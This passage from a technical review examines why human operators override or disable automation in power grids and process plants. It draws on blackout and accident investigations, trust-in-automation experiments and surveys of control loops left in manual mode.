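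Shortly after noon the estimator stopped producing a usable solution because its model did not reflect the loss of a line in Indiana. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the problem, corrected the model and obtained a good solution by about one o'clock, but went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then a second line had failed, which the model also showed as in service, so the estimator still didn't work. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the estimator was out of effective use from 12:15 to 16:04. The uncontrolled cascade began a minute or two later. The task force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, had given the period as 12:37 to 15:34 and attributed it to human error combined with the loss of the second line.

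The program could not have prevented the blackout by itself, because people would have had to act on its warnings. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout started, had also lost its alarm software. Its operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect a fault, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). This was a software failure rather than an override, but it meant two organisations lost their warnings on the same afternoon. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for understanding its own system poorly and for letting trees grow too close to its lines.

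In February 2008, a Florida Power & Light engineer disabled protection at the Flagami substation in Miami while investigating a fault. On 23 and 24 February, dispatchers had tried to disconnect a shunt reactor, a coil that lowers voltage, and each time a relay tripped a circuit breaker (FERC, 2009). On 26 February, the utility sent the engineer to test the switch the dispatchers had used. He disabled both the primary protection and the backup that operates if a breaker fails to open, presumably so that the test would not cause another trip.

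The switch failed during the test and caused a short circuit. Local relays would normally have cleared it in about a tenth of a second. Instead it lasted about 1.7 seconds, according to NERC's *Relay Maintenance Practices* (2008). That was long enough for the voltage disturbance to disconnect power stations well beyond the substation. FERC (2010) puts the losses at 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,650 megawatts of customer demand. Under-frequency relays disconnected some of those customers, as designed.

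T&D World's *Florida Outage* (2008) reports the utility's preliminary finding that human error was the main immediate cause. The utility stated that the engineer had acted without authorisation and that its procedures did not allow staff to disable both levels of protection at once. The finding does not explain why he thought the test required disabling both, or why one person could do so without being stopped.

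### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators investigated and published its final report in March 2026. The panel found no single root cause but several factors, including the operators' manual actions half an hour before the blackout.

Those actions were a response to oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth. One began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with about 0.63 swings a second. Another began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, with about 0.2 swings a second. Engineers use a damping ratio to describe how quickly an oscillation dies away. At a ratio of zero, the oscillation continues at the same size, and below zero it grows.

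The Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol for such events. Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* lists the measures by episode, based on the panel's earlier factual report. In the first episode, operators reconnected transmission lines within Spain, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and changed the control mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. In the second episode, they disconnected shunt reactors and cut exports by another 500 megawatts. Accounts differ on whether they reconnected ten or eleven lines in total.

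The change to the direct-current link is the clearest override among these measures. The link had been imitating an ordinary alternating-current line, so its flow adjusted automatically to conditions at both ends, until the operators fixed the flow at a constant value. Cutting exports also replaced part of the market schedule. Spanish operators already switch lines and shunt reactors by hand, so those steps were not overrides.

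The panel judged that the measures had successfully damped the oscillations, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing by the European association of grid operators. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from grid measurements that the damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6 per cent at the end of the first episode and about 4 per cent at the end of the second. The paper also tests line switching in models of the western North American grid. In a model of the 1996 blackout there, disconnecting any one of three lines between California and Oregon reduced damping from 4.8 per cent to about 2 per cent in two cases and to minus 4 per cent in the third. In a model of conditions on an April 2026 afternoon, losing two lines reduced damping only from 8.6 to 7.2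 per cent. Reconnecting lines can therefore help, but how much depends on the line and the state of the grid.

It is harder to say how much the change to the direct-current link contributed, because the operators made it alongside the other measures. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the fixed-power mode has been highly effective at damping oscillations over the years, though it was defending its own decision. There is also some doubt about the first episode, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, attributes to the controls of a renewable power plant. Bialek notes that the usual remedies may not work on oscillations of that type.

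*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, disputes the panel's positive verdict. It calls the mitigation relatively ineffective because the damping ratio was close to zero during the oscillations. This is weak evidence, since any sustained oscillation has a damping ratio near zero by definition, and the mitigation should be judged by what happened after the operators acted. EPRI's stronger argument is that several oscillations followed one another that morning, which suggests that the measures treated the symptoms but not the cause. The review also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage control during the morning and warns that so many can impair operators' awareness of the grid's state. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and the panel had criticized the voltage support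 from some conventional power stations.

The measures also raised voltage, through a quantity called reactive power. This is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment containing coils or capacitors. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both:

net absorption = X · I² − B · V²

where I is the current, V the voltage, and X and B are properties of the line. Suppose that a line absorbs 80 units because of its current and produces 60 because of its voltage, a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, the absorption falls to a quarter, or 20 units, and the line becomes a net producer of 40. Reconnecting lines spread the same power over more of them, and cutting exports reduced the power they carried, so both had this effect. Disconnecting the shunt reactors removed equipment whose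 purpose is to absorb reactive power.

Switching the direct-current link to a fixed flow had no direct effect on voltage, according to Bialek. Some summaries, such as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, obscure this by listing the change with the export cut and the reconnected lines and reporting that "these measures" raised the voltage. The fixed flow did add to the power shortage, because Spain went on exporting over the link after its own power stations began to disconnect.

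After the oscillations, the voltage was still within its permitted range, and by 12:32 it had settled below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Their controls kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so they also absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates this reduction at about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected plants that had been absorbing another 165 megavars. The voltage rose further and disconnected more plants, and each disconnection reduced absorption further.

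At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators could connect the rest only by hand, including some reactors they had switched off during the oscillations. The panel found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, as Albustami and Taha report, and recommended automatic switching. This fits Bainbridge's argument that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response. Automatic load shedding, designed for power shortages, did operate, but it raised the voltage further by disconnecting customers. Bialek notes that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

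### How the causes compare

The table sets out why people intervened in each case and how the intervention contributed to harm.

| Incident | Override | Apparent reason | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Cut back emergency injection | Feared overfilling the system | The reactor was losing water |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | Triggered a protection system by hand | Wanted to start feedwater early | Wrong buttons isolated both steam generators |
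| Formosa, 2004 | Bypassed a valve interlock | Probably thought the reactor was empty | The reactor was under pressure |
| Bayer, 2008 | Bypassed start-up interlocks | Heater too small to meet their condition | Methomyl built up and reacted |
| MISO, 2003 | Switched off automatic runs | Needed to correct the model | Nobody restored them promptly |
| Florida, 2008 | Disabled main and backup relays | Wanted to test a faulty switch | The test caused a short circuit |
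| Iberia, 2025 | Fixed a link's flow and cut exports | Needed to damp oscillations | Voltage rose, and exports continued during a shortage |

These cases involve only some of the six causes of overrides described earlier. The interventions at MISO and in Florida were planned, and Bayer's operators were working around inadequate equipment. At Three Mile Island and Formosa, the automation was responding to a condition that the operators did not know about or misread. At the catalytic cracker, by contrast, the operators knew that the air supply had failed, but the controller had not detected it. Low trust in sound automation, a major focus of the theory, may have contributed at Formosa if the operator thought the closed valve was faulty, but it does not explain the other cases.

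The bypasses also show that the simple arithmetic for a bypass can understate the risk, because it assumes that danger is equally likely at any time. In Florida the engineer removed the protection just as he began operating a suspect switch. At Formosa the interlock was holding the valve shut because the reactor was under pressure, and the operator bypassed it to open the valve. When people bypass protection because it has just acted, they are far more likely to need it than on an average day.

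How much blame the operator received depended partly on who investigated. Within days of the event, Florida Power & Light emphasised its engineer's breach of procedure. The presidential commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which had more time and no part in running the plants, gave more weight to design, training and earlier warnings.

### Selection and hindsight

All seven overrides are on record because something went badly wrong. When an operator switches off a malfunctioning controller and stabilizes the plant, there is usually only a log entry and no investigation. The successful manual work at Davis-Besse is well documented only because it followed a serious failure.

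Even a complete collection of accident reports would not show whether overrides are dangerous on the whole. Suppose a group of plants has 10,000 upsets. Operators override the automation in 2,000 of them, and 5 of those end in accidents, a rate of 0.25 per cent. Of the other 8,000, 40 end in accidents, a rate of 0.5 per cent. Someone who read only the five reports about overrides would see an operator's intervention before every accident, although the accident rate with an override was half the rate without one. Even the full figures would not prove that overriding reduced the risk, since operators might intervene more often in easier cases.

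Operators at Davis-Besse interrupted emergency injection in 1977 without damaging the core, and operators at Formosa bypassed an interlock in February 2004 without causing an explosion. At Bayer, workers had evidently used their start-up method before without an accident. Plant staff therefore see mainly the bypasses that end well, and accident investigators see mainly those that end badly, so either group's experience can mislead.

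Hindsight introduces a different bias. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005) summarises three experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Participants who knew how an event had turned out tended to see that outcome as relatively inevitable, which he called "creeping determinism". Accident investigators always know the outcome. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker adds in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators are seldom present during the events, so operators' actions can seem baffling later. To explain those actions, investigators have to reconstruct what the operators thought was happening.

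Even careful investigators find it difficult to set aside hindsight when judging operators' decisions. The commission on Three Mile Island described the confusion in the control room, where more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Yet it also wrote that falling pressure combined with steady temperature should clearly have alerted the operators to a loss of coolant. Those two readings are easy to pick out for a reader who already knows the valve was stuck open, but the operators had to find them among everything else on the panels, while a light suggested the valve was shut.

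Hindsight can also make a risky decision look sound. When both steam generators at Davis-Besse ran dry in 1985, the emergency procedure called for cooling the reactor by injecting water and releasing it through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because he expected feedwater to return soon. It did, so the decision looks like good judgement. If one more valve had jammed, the same decision might now be seen as a fatal delay. Under the decision rule described earlier, such a choice should depend on probabilities and losses, and a single outcome is weak evidence about either.

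Investigators' assumptions also affect their findings. A safety bulletin from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, warns that accident models often direct an investigation without anybody acknowledging it, an effect it calls "What You Look For Is What You Find". Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, note that people may explain even a major accident in a way that fits their existing theory. Investigators' affiliations can matter too. Experts from two unaffected grid companies led the Iberian panel, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists representatives of the Spanish, Portuguese and French operators among the panel's members. This gave the panel access to people who knew the systems, but it also meant that some members were assessing their own employers' protocol.

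### What one accident can establish

These objections apply most strongly to judgements about how often overrides cause harm and whether a particular operator should have known better. They apply less to findings about mechanisms, since one case is enough to show that an emergency hose can defeat a pressure interlock or that staff can forget to restart a program after a repair.

Engineers can also test many of the causal claims without relying on judgements of the operators. The conclusion that full injection would have protected the core at Three Mile Island depends on how much water entered and left the reactor. The Iberian panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the stored energy of spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha reproduced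 the same mechanism in a model of a 2,000-node network. Such results can still be wrong if the model is wrong, but they don't become more convincing because the blackout happened.

When an investigation shows how an accident happened, other companies can check their own plants for the same hazard. After the Formosa accident, a plant manager could check whether operators can open a pressurised vessel with a hose and whether they can read its pressure from where they stand. The manager would also need records of the uses that caused no accident to estimate how often operators use such a hose and how often they are right to.

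## Laboratory experiments on when operators take manual control

In a laboratory, the researcher decides when the automation fails and so knows whether an operator needed to step in. The simulator also records the harmless interventions that accident reports miss. In the best-known experiments, people ran a small simulated plant and could switch between automatic and manual control whenever they liked. These experiments are the main evidence for Lee and See's claim that operators favour manual control when they are more confident in themselves than in the automation.

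### The simulated pasteuriser

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments on a simulated milk pasteuriser. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant for a replication and describes how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the start, while hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. The pump has an automatic mode, which matches its flow to the incoming milk, and a manual mode, in which the operator types in a target. The operator always sets the heater's steam by hand.

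Muir and Moray introduced faults into the pump's control or its display. Some errors were constant, so participants could learn to expect them, and others varied. Participants reported their trust in questionnaires after each session. They based it mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other functions but not to independent equipment. Participants used the automation they trusted and did the rest by hand.

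If this holds in real plants, a faulty display for a pump could lead operators to override that pump's controller even when the controller is working correctly. The override log would record the intervention but not the faulty display that prompted it.

Muir and Moray also divided trust into predictability (the machine acts consistently), dependability (the operator can rely on it as a whole) and faith (it will cope with situations nobody has seen yet). They expected trust to begin with predictability and end with faith, but found the reverse. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, more than in the original study, in sessions of about three hours. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,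 lists the published version of this replication as failed. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, took the failure as a reason to run further replications.

The finding that failed to replicate was about what makes up trust, and the failure leaves open whether people use automation they trust. Two other results from the replication matter more for overrides. The new participants used automatic control more than the original ones had, and faults had a fairly small effect on their trust. Jieun Lee attributes the greater use of automation to the change in everyday technology since the 1980s. That is plausible, but the two groups were small, came from different countries and used different versions of the software. Whatever the cause, the amount of manual control in a pasteuriser experiment is a poor guide to the amount in a control room today.

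### How trust changes after a fault

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked participants' trust from one trial to the next in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) summarise the method in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*. A pump failed in a single trial on one day and in every trial on another. Participants rated the plant's predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it, on a ten-point scale. The instructions introduced all four ratings as ways to assess the plant's performance, which Dekarske and colleagues note may have led participants to tie their trust closely to output.

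The resulting model of trust is

Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t−1) + A₁ · Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ · Performance(t−1) + A₂ · Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ · Fault(t−1) + a(t)

where t is the number of the trial. The first term carries over part of the previous trial's trust, with φ₁ as the share that survives. A₁ is the effect of the plant's output in the current trial and A₂ the effect of a fault, which is negative. The two terms with t−1 adjust for the previous trial's output and fault, and φ₂ and φ₃ set the size of those adjustments. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

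The carry-over makes trust slow to change. For example, if φ₁ is 0.5, the two adjustment terms are zero, and a fault in a single trial lowers trust by four points, trust is still down two points one trial later and one point after two, although the pump now works perfectly. According to Jieun Lee's summary, when the fault continued, trust was lowest at the start and partly recovered while the pump was still faulty, perhaps because participants had learned to work around the fault, but it did not return to its earlier level.

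Faults also affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews this and later work and concludes that people lose trust in automation quickly and regain it slowly. It therefore treats this asymmetry as a basic property of trust, along with the carry-over of trust from one moment to the next.

### Trust, self-confidence and habit

An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller may still leave it on if they expect to do even worse by hand. John Lee therefore measured both trust in the automatic controllers and confidence in manual control in the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). The thesis reports four experiments on a pasteuriser with three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994.

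The model from this work predicts how much an operator uses a controller. In simplified notation,

Use(t) = φ · Use(t−1) + A · [Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + B · Bias + a(t)

Use(t) is the share of trial t that the operator spends in automatic mode. The first term represents habit, since operators tend to stay in the mode they used last time. The second is the difference between trust and self-confidence, so a fault that lowers both equally leaves this term unchanged. Bias is the individual's standing preference for automatic or manual control, and a(t) is again random variation.

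In a hypothetical case, φ is 0.5, each point of difference between trust and self-confidence adds 5 percentage points to an operator's use of the controller, and the bias term adds 30. If trust exceeds self-confidence by three points, use settles at 90 per cent. If a fault then reverses the difference to minus three, use falls to 60 per cent in the next trial (45 − 15 + 30), then to 45, and eventually settles at 30. Without the habit term and with the other values unchanged, it would fall to 15 per cent at once. An operator with a strong habit can therefore keep using a controller after losing trust in it, and keep avoiding one after regaining trust.

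The model explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use across the three controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but part of it must come from the habit term. If people rarely change mode, their last choice predicts the next one well, whatever the reason for it. Another experiment produced similar results with different faults and found that the individual biases matched participants' general attitudes to automation. In another, participants checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. Distrust can therefore take up an operator's attention even when it does not lead to an override.

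A smooth equation also hides how people actually switch. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, used data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser for 38 trials of four minutes each. In most trials a participant spent either all of the time in automatic mode or none of it. Gao and Lee therefore added a threshold. Their operator has a preference P for automatic control, equal to trust minus self-confidence, and updates it at each step n:

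P(n) = (1 − s) · P(n−1) + s · (C_A − C_M) + noise

C_A is the capability of the automation, C_M is the capability of the operator's manual control, and s is the weight given to new information. This version assumes the operator can see both capabilities perfectly. The operator switches to manual only when P falls below −θ and returns to automatic only when P rises above θ. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and θ at about 0.27.

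Suppose the automation's capability is 1.0, the operator's is 0.7 and P starts at 0.3. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. Without noise, P falls to −0.10 and then to −0.30, so the operator switches to manual at the second step. After the repair, P rises to 0, 0.15, 0.225, 0.26 and 0.28, and the operator returns to automatic only at the fifth step. If the automation were better than the operator by only 0.2, P would never pass the threshold, and the operator would never return to automatic, despite having an accurate view of both options.

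Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions of the experiment. They chose some of the parameters to fit the same data, so these figures don't test the model's predictions for new operators. The experiment also tested a remedy by having some participants hear a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant while others heard unrelated noise. With the informative sound, trust followed the automation's actual capability more closely and recovered sooner.

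### The formaldehyde plant experiments

Researchers in Turin and Dublin studied a later stage, when automation has failed and the operator has to take over. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff, and their mean age was 25. The analysis covers 87 of them. According to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues' 2024 companion paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, participants had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults.

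In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly and control the pump carefully in the meantime. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and the reactor began to overheat while many alarms sounded. The manual control for the cooling water had failed too, so participants could do no more than keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes that a colleague in the field was expected to need to repair the cooling.

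The researchers divided the participants into four groups, each given more support than the one before. The last group had an AI system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to take. Nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario. The table gives the success rates for the other two scenarios, estimated using a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model.

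| Support | Backup nitrogen supply | Overheating reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% |
| Alarms ranked by priority, paper procedures | 87% | 52% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI support | 91% | 31% |

Ranking the alarms appears to have helped most when there were many of them. In the overheating scenario, the first two groups' failure rates differed significantly (p = 0.034). This is moderate evidence at best, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between those groups, and one or two would be expected to reach significance at the 5 per cent level by chance. The apparent decline from the second group to the fourth could easily be chance, since neither step was significant.

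A second statistical model, a logistic regression, ranks the four groups differently in the overheating scenario. Its estimated success rates rise steadily from 31 per cent in the first group to 45 per cent in the group with AI support. But the model uses a single coefficient for all four groups, which assumes a steady trend, so it can't easily represent support that helps at first and then stops helping. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the AI support made the hardest fault easier or harder to handle.

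In the two easier scenarios, the group with AI support switched to manual and brought the pressure back to normal sooner than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the nitrogen supply scenario, the consequences for the plant were also less severe. In the overheating scenario, the only significant difference was that the group with AI support acknowledged more alarms.

The companion paper reports that many participants with AI support set its advice aside and followed the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, believed that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. These participants were overriding a recommendation, and familiarity and confusing presentation seem to have mattered as much as the quality of the advice. One participant shut the plant down by accident because the emergency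 shutdown button was the same blue as the button for closing a display. As at Davis-Besse, the command would look deliberate in the log, although the operator never meant to give it.

### Which behaviour predicted success

Amazu and colleagues also tested whether data that a real control room could record would predict failure. The number of alarms was the most informative predictor, followed by the scenario. The number of alarms acknowledged, the number of plant displays opened and the response time were less informative.

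The time people took to switch from automatic to manual had no predictive value in either model. This is easy to explain in the overheating scenario, where manual control of the cooling water did not work. More generally, switching to manual takes one click, and the outcome depends on what the operator does next. How quickly operators take over may therefore be a poor measure of their performance.

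The Bayesian network classified 89.5 per cent of outcomes correctly, but the scenarios differed so much in difficulty that many outcomes could be predicted from the scenario alone. Going by the network's own success rates, always predicting failure for the overheating reactor and success otherwise would be right about 82 per cent of the time. The number of alarms is also partly a result of failure, because a plant sets off more alarms as an operator loses control of it. A count taken over the whole scenario therefore can't show that the number of alarms would give a supervisor early warning.

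Response time has a similar problem because it measured different things in different scenarios. In the easiest scenario it was the time until the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve, but in the overheating scenario it was closer to how long the participant kept the reactor under control, so a longer time was better. In the full logistic regression, participants who opened more displays failed less often, other things being equal, although the researchers had expected that opening many displays might be a sign of poor awareness. These participants may have been looking for the cause of the fault instead of reacting to the latest alarm.

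The researchers also used questionnaires. Participants who rated their awareness of the situation as high failed less often, and those who reported a heavy workload failed more often. Training and familiarity made no significant difference, but the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect because all participants had received the same hour of training and few had worked in a control room.

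### Frequent faults and no real losses

These designs can show that a fault causes people to change mode, because the researchers chose when the faults occurred. The evidence that people switch because of changes in trust or self-confidence is weaker, because researchers cannot set either directly and a fault also changes other things, such as the workload and the participant's understanding of the plant.

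Faults were also far more common than in a working plant. In the juice pasteuriser data, 20 of the 38 trials had a fault in either the automatic or the manual control. Participants ran the plant for about two and a half hours, so they met a faulty trial every eight minutes on average. People who expect faults watch for them. Experiments of this length also cannot test Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use.

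The experiments may also make distrust look easier to repair than it is. Every trial in the juice pasteuriser experiment began in automatic mode, which interrupted the cycle of disuse and distrust that Lee and See describe. Participants saw the controller operate every four minutes whether or not they trusted it, so Gao and Lee modelled its capability as always visible. In a refinery, a controller that operators have switched off may stay off until somebody argues for turning it back on.

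Participants also lost nothing of value when they made errors. Jieun Lee paid participants 2,460 yen a session, and the burnt milk was simulated. The decision rule described earlier depends on the consequences of each error for the operator, and a student in a simulator has little reason to fear either an accident or a manager's questions about a needless shutdown. The pasteuriser results are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect, such as whether faults reduce the use of automation, than about how often an operator in a real plant would intervene.

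In the formaldehyde experiments the automation had always failed, so taking manual control was never a mistake. The experiments therefore can't show how often people override automation that is working, or whether AI support would make them do so less often.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Experiments in full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms avoid some of these objections because the participants are licensed operators using realistic displays and procedures, though the losses are still simulated. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson have used such simulators to test two common beliefs about automation.

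Studies disagree on whether more automation makes people less aware of what the plant is doing. Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. But people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces.

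This is the clearest disagreement between findings from professionals and the mainly laboratory-based research. Professionals may keep track of the plant better because they know it well and work in crews. But Wickens and colleagues, including Onnasch, replied in 2020 that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off. They objected to the type of automation it used, its measure of awareness and its lack of a measure of routine performance. They also argued that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off, and that the study may have been too small to detect it. Small samples are hard to avoid in this field because licensed operators are few and their time is expensive. A null result from a small study is a reason to doubt that the loss of awareness is universal, but it does not justify assuming that professionals are immune to it.

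The other belief is that operators do better when displays show what the automation is doing and why, a principle called automation transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported benefits for licensed operators, although these varied with how designers applied the principle. Results for professionals and students broadly agree on this point. The sound in the juice pasteuriser experiment was also a form of transparency, and it brought participants' trust closer to what the automation could do.

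## Surveys and site studies of controllers and guards switched off in plants

A controller in a working plant can stay in manual mode for years, far longer than the few hours of a laboratory session. Plant computers record the mode of every loop, so engineers can count the loops in manual, look for the causes and repair them. Bypassed protection is harder to count because people who bypass it without permission seldom write it down.

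### How many loops run in manual

Honeywell, which sells control systems and a service for assessing them, published one of the larger surveys of control loops. Desborough and Miller (2002), in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, classified 26,000 loops from a range of process industries. They compared each loop's variability with the lowest that any controller could achieve, and checked whether the loop oscillated. They rated 16 per cent of the loops excellent, 16 per cent acceptable, 22 per cent fair and 10 per cent poor. The remaining 36 per cent were "open loop", meaning that the controller was not regulating anything much of the time.

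Open loop is a broader category than manual mode. It covered any loop that spent more than 30 per cent of the record either in manual or with its output stuck at a limit, for example because the valve was fully open. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller say that operators had taken almost 30 per cent of loops out of automatic control. They say that some of these loops were in their normal mode, such as a controller needed only during start-up, but many others were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of an operating problem.

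In 1993 David Ender, president of Techmation, wrote that operators ran more than 30 per cent of the controllers at a typical plant by hand, and that 65 per cent were poorly tuned or deliberately detuned to hide other problems. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) calls these findings compelling but anecdotal. Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but he had no software that could analyse large numbers of loops, and his article's figure for sticking valves came from only 31 valves in a single system. Automation World's *Measure First to Improve Control System Performance* (2014) still gave 20 to 30 per cent as the typical share of controllers run by hand.

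Nash's own count, from 116 plants, is much lower. In those plants, 14 per cent of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5 per cent left it occasionally. He attributes the fall to better control equipment and to tools that give operators more confidence. Nash runs Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, and the 116 plants were its customers. They had already paid for help in finding controllers outside their normal mode, so they probably had fewer of them than other plants.

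The definition had also changed. Suppose a plant has 1,000 loops, with 300 in manual, and manual is the normal mode for 160 of those. Counting every loop in manual gives 30 per cent, while counting only loops outside their normal mode gives 14 per cent. Some of the apparent progress since 1993 could therefore come from the new definition. All these figures are at least six years old, so they are weak evidence about plants in 2026.

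Paulonis and Cox (2002), in *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement*, report that about 30 per cent of Eastman Chemical's loops were in manual at any given time. The company counted its own loops and was not selling a remedy. The vast majority of the loops in manual were there for reasons other than poor performance. Some belonged to processes that were not running or to operating modes that did not need them. Others only held data, or remained in the system after engineers changed the process. Paulonis and Cox accept that other companies may differ, but they warn against drawing quick conclusions from the percentage.

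Their finding weakens some estimates of the cost of manual operation. For a refinery with 3,000 loops, Automation World estimates a lost investment of over $6 million by assuming that at least 600 are in manual and valuing each at $10,000. If most of those loops were idle for the reasons Eastman found, switching them to automatic would recover little. An algorithm trained on the log could similarly mistake idle loops for ones that operators distrust.

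### Why operators give up on a loop

Some of the remaining loops are in manual because they really do work better that way. A sticking valve is the clearest case.

A control loop may regulate a flow through a valve that moves only in jumps of one percentage point. The correct flow might need the valve 50.5 per cent open, but the valve can rest only at 50 or 51. At 50 the flow is slightly low, so the accumulated error slowly raises the controller's output until the force on the valve is large enough to make it jump to 51. The flow is then slightly high, so the output falls until the valve jumps back. This cycle continues for as long as the controller is on. According to AIChE, the output appears in the plant's records as a sawtooth wave and the measurement as a square wave.

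If the operator switches to manual, the valve stays still and the flow settles slightly off target. AIChE recommends switching to manual as a quick test, because if the measurement settles while the valve is held still, the valve may be sticking. An operator who prefers manual in this situation is right that the controller is making things worse, but may not know that the cause is a sticking valve, which retuning the controller will not fix.

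A valve can start sticking without anyone making an obvious mistake. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team checked valves for leaks and tightened the packing, the seal around the moving stem, on any that leaked. Weeks later, operators complained that loops had become sluggish and were oscillating, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again. Engineers may also set a valve to ignore small signals so that it lasts longer, which has a similar effect if overdone.

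Poor tuning can make a loop oscillate even with a perfect valve. Suppose that a controller acts once a minute and that each action removes a fraction *g* of the error:

next error = (1 − g) · present error

With g at 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With g at 1.8, each correction overshoots, and the error goes from 10 to −8, then 6.4, then −5.1. When g is above 2, the swings grow with each correction.

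A controller can also be well tuned for one way of running the plant and badly tuned for another. AIChE gives the example of an ethylene plant's cracking heater. Engineers normally tune its temperature controller during cracking, a reaction that absorbs heat. When operators later burn carbon deposits out of the tubes, the reaction releases heat, and the same change in fuel affects temperature quite differently. If the effect doubled, a controller with g at 0.9 would behave as if g were 1.8, and the operator would see a loop that had worked for weeks begin to swing. Engineers can prevent this by having the control system change the tuning automatically with the operating mode.

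Operators also lose confidence in slow controllers. In some configurations, the proportional term responds to the measurement but not to the error, so the controller does not react immediately to a new setpoint. AIChE notes that some operators stay in manual because of this sluggish response.

A faulty sensor gives the operator a stronger reason to intervene. If a flow meter freezes at a reading below the setpoint, the controller keeps opening the valve until it is fully open, whatever the real flow is. Other faulty sensors produce heavy noise or sudden jumps, which the controller passes on to the valve. A wrong calibration is harder to notice. For example, a level gauge calibrated for the wrong liquid density can give a steady reading that is well above or below the real level.

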